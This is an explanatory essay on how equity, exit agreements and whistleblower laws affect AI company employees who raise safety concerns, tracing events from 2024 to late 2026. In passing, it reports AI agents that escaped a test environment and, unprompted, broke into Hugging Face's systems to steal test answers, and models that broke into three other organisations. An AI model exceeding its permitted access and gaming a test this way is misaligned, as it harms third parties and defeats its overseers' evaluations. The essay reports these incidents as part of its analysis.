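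Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because they don't trade on a stock exchange. Staff usually wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy employees' shares at a set price. The company decides when to hold one, who may sell and how much. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, by Victor and Woo, describes a sale that let some of OpenAI's staff cash out. Employees left out of such a sale hold valuable shares that they can't easily turn into cash. A stock market listing weakens the company's control, because it no longer has to arrange each sale. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed to go public by June 2026.

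Equity gives an employee two reasons to stay quiet. Criticism could lower the share price, and the company might be able to cancel the employee's shares in response. For someone with $2 million in shares, a 1% fall in the company's value would cost $20,000, while cancellation would cost the full $2 million. The share price alone is thus a fairly weak reason for one employee to hide a doubt, but a contract that allows cancellation can make the financial risk a hundred times larger.

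### OpenAI's exit agreements

According to an investigation by the news site Vox, quoted by the blogger Hasnain, OpenAI staff who left and wanted to keep their vested units, the company's form of equity, were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days". Vox's reporter, Kelsey Piper, had also seen the exit agreement, which barred departing staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Admitting that the agreement existed would also break it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later acknowledged that the threat to vested equity had been in the company's documents since 2019.

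*OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's account of how OpenAI pressured former employees. In two cases, the papers they were asked to sign expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. Most people gave in, but when one former employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI switched from warning that it could cancel his equity to warning that it could prevent him from selling it.

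Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle very powerful AI responsibly, left the company in 2024 without signing its non-disparagement agreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit, estimates that he risked about $2 million in vested equity, or 85% of his family's net worth. He first disclosed his decision on the internet forum LessWrong, and Vox reported on the agreement that May.

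Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. A few days later Vox published company documents that he and Jason Kwon had signed. The signatures show that both men could have known about the provision, but they may have signed without reading closely, as executives often do. Kwon said that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier and took the blame for the delay.

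OpenAI then promised not to cancel vested equity, whatever people had signed, and emailed former employees to release them from the non-disparagement terms. It is less clear how many received the email. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argues that OpenAI had prevented hundreds of people from criticising it and that very few had publicly confirmed their release. AIWI cites figures of more than 500 people bound by the terms and 5 who confirmed their release. The rest may also have been released without saying so, since they would have had no particular reason to announce it.

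OpenAI repeated to US senators that it had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity. That may well be true, but it reveals little about the clause's effect, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat if nearly everyone signs in response to it. Someone with $2 million at stake who saw even a 5% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $100,000. The senators had also asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude critics from its share sales, but its answer dealt only with cancelled equity.

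Former staff rarely criticised OpenAI before 2024, but their silence was very weak evidence that they had no serious complaints. Those who did would have been as quiet as those who had none, and the secrecy clause stopped outsiders from finding out why.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight and are required to tell the public little. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law offered no help because it protects reports of illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

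The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to stop using vested equity to punish critics. They wanted an anonymous channel to each company's board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation, and a culture in which staff could raise concerns openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their boldest demand was that companies not retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed. They accepted that staff should try the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one exists.

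The signatures on "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" are a small piece of evidence about strategic silence. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. OpenAI had already withdrawn its threat to vested equity, but current staff could still lose their jobs, their unvested shares and their colleagues' goodwill. Thirteen self-selected signatories can't show how common such doubts were at OpenAI, but they do show that some of the people who had doubts did not feel safe saying so under their own names.

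OpenAI was not the only company with such terms. A critic of the industry said, citing private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. The critic knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London were protesting against contracts that bar some of them from criticising Google even after they leave. *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Google says it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed the terms for new employees. The staff want it removed from existing contracts too. If Google really does not intend to use the clause, it would lose little by removing it, and researchers would no longer have to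 guess how far to trust an executive's word.

### What the law protects

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to get more information out of AI companies. That September California passed SB 53, the first US state law to protect AI whistleblowers specifically. Employees who work on serious safety risks can report a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to act, and frontier developers may not silence or punish them for it. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. The law protects only reports of catastrophic danger, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that SB 53 covers fewer kinds of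 worker than an earlier Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends that protection to people who report breaches of its own rules. In late 2025 the EU opened an online tool through which AI workers can report concerns securely. These protections help an employee whose company has skipped a required safety test, but may not help one who fears a danger that no rule covers.

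US Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close this gap for AI workers nationwide. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. An employee punished for reporting could seek reinstatement, back pay and damages. The bill would also prevent companies from using contracts signed in advance to force such disputes into private arbitration.

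Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, use a recent incident to explain the difference. During a test of its hacking skills, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Sayidali and colleagues think it unclear whether current US law would protect an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. SB 53 probably would not, unless the employee had reason to expect damage far greater than a break-in at one company. Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. Koch founded AIWI, which campaigns for laws like this, but readers can check the comparison against the wording of the laws.

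The bill has moved slowly. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 it was still in a Senate committee, with only one of the committee's 23 members among its sponsors (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The protections were therefore not yet law, and an amendment can still drop out when the two chambers agree on a final text.

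Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill gives employees a general right to criticise their company in public, the right Kokotajlo refused to sign away. Retaliation is also hard to prove. When OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch, it said the two were unconnected, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that is true. Courts may soon have to decide similar questions. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that an engineer sued Elon Musk's company xAI in California in June 2026, claiming it fired him for repeatedly warning about its chatbot, Grok.

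### What company policies promise

AI companies have argued against some of these laws while writing their own rules. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic openly supported SB 53. When AIWI ran a campaign asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

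OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, a few months after reports that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever barred staff from speaking to them. Anthropic later published a policy without a scandal to prompt it, and OpenAI then published a revised version of its own in January 2026.

According to OpenAI (2026), its revised policy allows employees to raise concerns about AI safety, the law or company rules, and forbids retaliation. They can go to a manager, call the Integrity Line, an anonymous 24-hour hotline, or report to government agencies, including the SEC and California's attorney general. Current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

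OpenAI opened the hotline in April 2024, a month before Vox revealed the exit agreements. For a short time, it invited staff to report problems anonymously while its exit agreements put at risk the savings of those who left and spoke out. The hotline also falls short of what the Right to Warn signatories asked for. OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and only certain issues go to a committee of the board. As Transformer noted of the earlier policy, a lawyer whose job is to defend the company may be a poor judge of a complaint against it.

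In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored eight companies' policies. The table gives the results for the five American companies.

| Score out of 10 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report and who may use them | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| How the company investigates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
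| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Protection for AI safety concerns | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

None of the three Chinese companies averaged more than 0.5. The scores predate OpenAI's revision and the publication of Anthropic's policy, so both companies might score higher now. Anthropic scored zero for how easy its policy was to find, but received full marks for stating that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot block safety reports. AIWI's *AI labs’ internal channels*, which reviewed seven companies, also found that their channels varied widely in what they covered, how they protected staff and how independently they reviewed complaints.

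The leading companies scored well for their promises but badly for how they handle reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored zero for acknowledging a report within a week, for watching for retaliation after a case closes and for measuring whether the system works. Google came top overall and scored 7 for its exceptions to non-disparagement agreements, yet a year later its London researchers were asking it to remove a lifetime ban on criticism. A company can allow formal safety reports and still forbid public criticism, but an employee who read both the exceptions and the ban would have reason to be unsure which applied to her.

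### Whether anyone uses the channels

A written policy does not show whether employees know about it, trust it or get results from it. If a company's hotline receives no safety reports in a year, its staff may have no concerns, or they may expect that calling would only get them into trouble. The hotline records in the previous section suggest that many reports can be a good sign.

Koch has asked companies to publish how many reports they receive and what happened to them. OpenAI had not agreed to do so by the end of 2025. Such figures would need careful reading, because a company could count complaints about expenses and office disputes along with warnings about a model. The most useful figures would cover only safety concerns, and would show what share led to a change and how many of the people who raised them were still at the company a year later.

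AIWI's collection of cases gives some idea of what happens when internal channels fail. It covers six named whistleblowers in AI and other technology companies, all of whom tried internal channels first, and sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists. Six of the sixteen concerned OpenAI and five concerned xAI. The collection leaves out any concern that a manager quietly fixed, and AIWI did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts, so it can't show how often internal channels work.

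In February 2026, anonymous insiders said that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages and emails, and used it to work out which employees could have leaked information to the press. Companies have legitimate reasons to look for leaks, but an employee who knows about such a tool may doubt that any report she makes will stay anonymous, particularly as the security team also helps handle reports from the Integrity Line.

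Asking the staff would be a more direct way to find out. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. The questions cover the concerns staff could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated and the channels for disclosing them. AIWI has promised a report on the answers.

As with all anonymous evidence, the more the survey does to check who is answering, the less anonymous a nervous employee will feel. AIWI promises to collect no metadata (records of how and when someone connects) and lets respondents leave out their employer's name. But to exclude impostors, it includes trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the form. Those who respond may also be unusually worried or unusually keen on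 whistleblowing, so the answers will be better evidence about which obstacles exist than about how many employees face them.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Employees freed from a non-disparagement clause still have a financial stake in the company if they hold its shares. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes paying cash to the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Nearly all of them receive much of their pay in equity, which would probably lose value if their employer stopped releasing models, so they stand to lose large sums by raising the alarm. Paying them in cash would remove most of that conflict. One reader added that the change looks easy to make, so outsiders could learn something from whether a company makes it.

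Nobody has measured whether evaluators who own shares rate the same model as safer than evaluators without shares do, so how much equity distorts such judgements is unknown. In the experiments on wishful thinking, people who feared a loss showed the bias, especially when the evidence was hard to interpret, but people who hoped for a prize did not. Evaluators with vested shares may be prone to the same bias, because they already own what they might lose and evidence about a new model's dangers is often ambiguous.

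Cost is an obvious objection to paying evaluators in cash instead of shares, but a weak one for a large company. If 50 evaluators each receive $500,000 a year in shares, replacing the shares with cash would cost $25 million a year. A young start-up might not have the money, but this would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing.

Removing evaluators' equity could make them harder to recruit. A researcher who joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models worried that, if evaluators received nothing in place of equity, safety work would pay much less than work on making models more capable. It would then lose people who care about both safety and money. Even if pay were equal at the start, colleagues with equity would become far richer than evaluators whenever the share price rose. The people most willing to take cash instead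 would probably be those with lower expectations for the company's shares. Having some doubters among the people who check a company's models may be useful, though it might be a drawback in most other jobs.

Several Anthropic employees who debated the proposal had planned to give away much of their equity. One had made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity and expected to donate most of the rest. He said Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their equity, and later employees' donations one to one, on up to a quarter.

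Pledging shares to charity makes an employee's financial motive less selfish, but it doesn't reduce the amount at stake. Suppose an early employee has $4 million in shares and pledges half. With a three-to-one match, charities would receive $8 million and he would keep $2 million. If the match also consists of shares, a 10% fall in the price would lose him $200,000 and the charities $800,000. If he cares deeply about those charities, he may have more reason to hope that a model is safe than a colleague who plans to spend the money on himself.

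The employees disagreed about how much equity affected their judgement. One said that when he argued internally for steps that would cost Anthropic money, he did not notice his shares influencing him at all. Others replied that people are often unaware of what influences them. He accepted this, and said that his friends, his secure and prestigious job and his wish not to upset colleagues biased him much more than the money did. His report is honest, but a motivated belief feels like any other belief to the person who holds it. He may also be right that the other pressures matter more, and paying employees in cash instead of shares would not remove them.

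The researcher who joined in November 2025 took the conflict more seriously and accepted the equity anyway. He wanted the money partly to donate and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects, and he said he might give it up later if his role changed. He also pointed out that the company's leaders have both the most equity and the most influence. Paying only the evaluators in cash would not help much if an executive with a large shareholding could overrule them.

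Owning shares can even make an employee's warning more persuasive to her colleagues. If she tells them that a delay would cost her as much as it would cost them, they can't easily accuse her of not caring about the company. Outsiders may find her warning less persuasive because she owns shares, since many already think that AI companies talk about danger to advertise their products. They would probably trust an evaluator without shares more, whether she was raising an alarm or saying that a model was safe.

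Neither the proposal nor the employees who debated it gave an example of a company that pays its risk evaluators this way. To test whether the change matters, a company could pay a random half of its new evaluators in cash instead of equity of equal value, and compare how the two groups rate the same models.

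## Safety warnings from AI company staff in 2026

The four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 all did so anonymously. Another letter about AI risk appeared on 28 July 2026, and 272 OpenAI employees put their names to it that day. Most of them presumably owned shares or were waiting for some to vest. Their signatures are evidence that owning equity does not reliably stop employees from voicing safety doubts, but only to the extent that they risked something by signing.

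### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills. The agents reached the internet and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the test answers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that OpenAI took several days to realise what had happened. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations.

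The disclosure probably made safety doubts easier to voice. Employees who feared that a model might escape could now cite news reports, whereas before they had to rely on predictions or confidential test results.

### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared a week later. Its signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing everyone at once. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had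 spoken to many signatories, said they did not want a pause.

The request was modest enough for people with very different opinions to sign, as the comments some of them added show. An Anthropic engineer wrote that he did not think the current pace was dangerous, and a data scientist at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. An OpenAI researcher was afraid of every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon, and a manager at Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, "insane and suicidal".

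In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thought that the vagueness was deliberate and that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded statement. He also quotes harsher criticism from Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic by default. Soares objected to the opening line, which says that AI could create a much better future but that this is not guaranteed. He compared the signatories to engineers who know that a bridge may collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the commute. A signature shows that someone wants the world to be able to slow AI down, but it doesn't show how dangerous that person thinks AI is.

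### Who signed, and who hid their name

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the public list, saved on the first day by a user of the code-sharing site GitHub. The copy has 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous. Anonymous entries still show the employer, so signatories can be counted by company. The last column of the table gives Andrew Trask's estimates, quoted by thezvi, of the share of each company's staff who signed. Trask divided the slightly higher signature counts from the evening of the first day by staff numbers from LinkedIn.

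| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous (%) | Signatories as % of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18 | 3.3 |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35 | 1.9 |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18 | – |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17 | – |
| All | 1,134 | 267 | 24 | – |

The Google percentage is probably too high, because the staff number seems to cover only Google DeepMind, but the signatories work across Google. About 96% of the staff at the three companies had not signed by that evening. Some disagreed, some had not heard of the letter, and some may have agreed but kept quiet. The organisers also seem to have focused on senior people, so the low percentages are a poor measure of how common the worry was.

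Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the July letter. Sorting may explain much of this difference, since people with safety doubts can gather at one company just as optimists gather at a start-up. Former OpenAI employees who thought the company put growth before safety founded Anthropic, and it has recruited on its reputation for safety ever since. Gizmodo reports that Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research related to mental health at OpenAI, left the company. She signed the letter as an Anthropic employee.

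### What it cost to sign

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Employees who signed a letter their chief executive had also signed were hardly defying him, and some people at Anthropic may have felt more awkward about not signing.

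In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI published a letter supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. They urged their employers to refuse to let the military use the companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that the letter had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and that about half were anonymous.

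The share of signatories who were anonymous fell from a half in February to a quarter in July, partly because Anthropic's staff signed only the second letter. Comparing Google's signatories across the two letters removes this effect. Even if every OpenAI signatory in February was anonymous, more than 40% of Google's must have been too, compared with 35% in July. The anonymous share at Google therefore fell at least slightly, and may have fallen further.

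This pattern fits the idea that people sign their names more readily when their company approves. In July, Google's staff were also the most likely to sign anonymously, and thezvi lists no endorsement from Google as a company. But he lists none from Meta either, where only 18% hid their names, so approval cannot explain everything. The letters also differed in whom they might anger. People who signed in February were opposing the US government as well as urging their employers to reject the government's terms, and a foreign researcher on a work visa might have feared the government more than her employer.

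The anonymity of the 128 unnamed signatories at Anthropic is harder to explain, since their chief executive had signed under his own name. They may have worried about harassment, future employers or a less sympathetic manager below him. Because they were anonymous, they could not have signed to please anyone at work, so their signatures are better evidence of sincere belief than many of the named ones, although the named ones did more to persuade the public.

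### A resignation two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon gave up much more than those who only signed the July letter. He had signed it by name, and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, which by his account was two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026).

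He did not say how many shares he gave up, but an invented example shows the kind of choice he faced. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, with the first eighth vesting after six months. Four months in, he could wait two more months, leave with $500,000 of shares, and publish the same warning. Someone who only wanted attention would have little reason to leave before then. Leaving early is therefore good evidence that he believed his warning, but not that the warning was correct.

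Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic while still holding OpenAI equity, which put some of his own money at risk. But that equity may also have made it easier for him to give up Anthropic shares. A colleague with a mortgage and no shares from an earlier employer might have had the same doubts but stayed until the vesting date.

He charged that "neither company is acting responsibly". OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, he wrote, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were racing to build superintelligence, an AI much smarter than any human, before anyone less careful could. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses, he did not call it fake. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to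 stay ahead of its competitors. He was mainly predicting what that pressure would do later, and readers could judge his warning without trusting his account of any secret event.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic then publicly agreed with parts of the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that developers had no reliable way to make their systems do what people intend. Both went well beyond the letter they had signed in July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

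The two managers spoke out while their company, Anthropic, was reportedly aiming to list its shares as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If owning equity always kept people from voicing doubts, they would have stayed quiet for another six weeks.

Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually hold the most equity, so if he is right, people with larger stakes in Anthropic do not tend to worry less. But this is one man's impression, and he may hear more worry from senior people because they feel freer to admit it.

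### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. All three had worked on safety and regularly posted about it in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident.

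The researchers say that OpenAI's reasons for firing them were a pretext. Balesni wrote that in his final call the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI risks and had helped review the incident. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

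OpenAI told NPR that the three fired safety researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns". In the memo, the research leader strongly agreed with the three on what the company should do next. OpenAI's public statement called the matter a "breach of trust" but did not describe what each person had done (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

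All three had signed the July letter by name, but 269 of their colleagues at OpenAI had too, so the signatures are unlikely to be why they were fired. Their posts and dealings with outsiders are more plausible causes, as are the violations OpenAI alleges. Both explanations may be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees it finds troublesome. Evidence that OpenAI had or hadn't fired people who broke the same rules but never criticised it would help outsiders choose between the explanations. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish such details, and outsiders have little basis for choosing until someone does.

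Staff who remain at OpenAI are not much freer to speak openly. In a letter to the company's safety leaders, the three dismissed employees warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to do so. The dismissals could have this effect even if every allegation against the three is true. An employee who doesn't know what could get her fired will avoid saying even things that are allowed, especially if she has a large block of unvested shares.

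The dismissals also show that the evidence most useful to outsiders is the hardest for staff to share safely. Anyone at OpenAI could sign a statement that AI might become dangerous, because it contained nothing confidential. An employee who wants to show an outside reviewer that a particular model is dangerous has to discuss logs, test results or internal messages, which are covered by a company's rules on sensitive information. Balesni said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

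### Leaving and staying

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI two days after the dismissals became public. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he called for the kind of rigour used at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

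Robinson objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response, which he argued "guarantees periodic failures". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes his warning that the failures grow as systems become more capable. In a hypothetical case where one launch in ten has a serious flaw that only users discover, 12 launches will probably include at least one such flaw. That may be tolerable while the worst flaw is an embarrassing answer, but it is much less so once a model can break into other companies.

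David Robinson, the lead writer of OpenAI's official safety reports, said in an interview that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). He may have reached this view only near the end of his time there. If he held it while he was still writing the reports, the public received them for a time without knowing what he thought of the company.

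Robinson and Coxon were part of a longer run of departures. Mrinank Sharma had left Anthropic's safety staff earlier in the year, and wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Gizmodo. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. He argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition leads every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He says it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as bad as OpenAI's.

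On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind today's AI, urged others to follow them. In an essay addressed to researchers he trained and those who learned from his work, Bengio (2026), in *Bengio*, he calls on those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings. "I fell into the trap of motivated reasoning," he writes, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. The stake he describes is his attachment to the work, and he doesn't mention shares. People can misjudge their own past motives, but if he is right, paying researchers in cash instead of shares would not remove a strong source of motivated belief.

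Employees who stay usually argue that someone will build these systems anyway, so it should be people who worry about them. Coxon attributed this reasoning to his colleagues at Anthropic, and Marks gave the fear of "less responsible" competitors as one reason why companies keep building. The belief is convenient for anyone with unvested shares, because it lets them keep the money and a clear conscience. That is a reason to check it, and some evidence supports it. In September Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. A careful company had apparently influenced a rival, though OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure by then.

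Staff who stay can also change their company. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI itself says its policy follows from what it sees in its technology.

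If many people took Bengio's advice, the companies would lose doubters faster than optimists. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 employees have serious safety doubts and half of those leave. The doubters fall from 20% of the staff to 11%, and those who remain have fewer allies in any argument about a launch. Outsiders would gain 100 people who can speak more freely, though their knowledge of the newest models would soon be out of date. Which effect matters more probably depends on whether the doubters were winning any arguments inside the company.

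### Why so many spoke

Some AI researchers have unusual power over their employers because the companies depend on a small number of specialists and compete to hire them. In 2025, this competition drove pay packages for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep such people. A specialist who could get another offer within a week has less to fear from annoying a manager than the laboratory staff at Theranos did.

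But the named signatories in July also included recruiters, account executives and a manager in user operations, who have much less bargaining power because a company could replace them fairly easily. Scarce skills did not protect the three researchers whom OpenAI fired. Bargaining power explains the clashes over policy and political donations better than it explains the number of signatories.

Wealth may also make it easier for staff to speak out. Mills notes that most of the researchers who resigned over safety before Coxon had worked for years, so their shares had presumably vested. Somebody who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose a job. Somebody who still holds vested shares can leave without forfeiting them, but loses money if her warning lowers the price. If wealth frees people to speak, the staff who have sold the most shares should be the most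 outspoken, but no public record shows who they are.

These warnings also did not obviously threaten the share price. The July signatories said, in effect, that their companies might soon automate AI research, which an investor could read as a good reason to buy. They proposed that everyone slow down together, so no company would fall behind its rivals. Within weeks of Hubinger's and Marks's posts, Anthropic had a record stock market debut. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the warnings, and calls for a slowdown did hurt AI shares in September. Still, staff who watched the debut had little reason to think that such warnings were costing them much money.

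The simplest explanation for the July letter is that executives agreed with it. This fits the endorsements, Altman's part in the wording and the low share of anonymous signatures at OpenAI, but it fits the rest of the year less well. In November, Axios interviewed more than 20 people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic and found researchers and executives divided over how fast to go. Some staff thought the companies should stop training new models for now, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*. Executives had endorsed only preparing for a slowdown.

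On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is better evidence of what its leaders believe than any letter they signed, because Amodei has a very large stake in the company and a delay gives rivals time to catch up. He had also been fairly consistent. He signed the July letter, called for the industry to slow down after Hubinger's post in September, and said after the stock market debut that Anthropic would not speed up until it was confident of its models' safety. A sceptic could reply that six weeks is short and that the delay came only after the shares had started trading. It is also unclear from the announcement how much of the decision was Amodei's own and how much was due to staff who might otherwise have left, as Coxon did.

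AI companies have slowed down before, but only briefly. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training to investigate the summer's incidents. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, less than six weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, it began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

Some AI company staff voiced safety doubts in 2026 while holding equity, so equity does not always silence such doubts. It may still have kept others quiet, because nobody knows how many more would have spoken without it. A company could investigate this by comparing staff whose shares vested just before 28 July with staff whose shares vested just after. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so if a higher proportion of the first group signed, unvested shares probably held back some of the second. The named signatures are public, but only the employers have the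 vesting dates.

### Doubts that stay out of sight

Some staff told an Axios reporter in November that they wanted an immediate pause, whereas the letter that more than a thousand people signed in July concerned a slowdown that might never be needed. Reporters tend to hear from people with strong opinions, so the interviews do not show how common this view was. They do suggest that some people's private doubts went further than they could have expressed by signing the letter.

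No one from Elon Musk's xAI signed the July letter, as thezvi points out. That absence doesn't show whether its staff were less worried than others or less willing to say so at a company that scored one out of ten for its whistleblowing policy. Even signing anonymously may have seemed unsafe to someone who expected to be the only signatory from xAI, because the letter would still have shown their employer's name.

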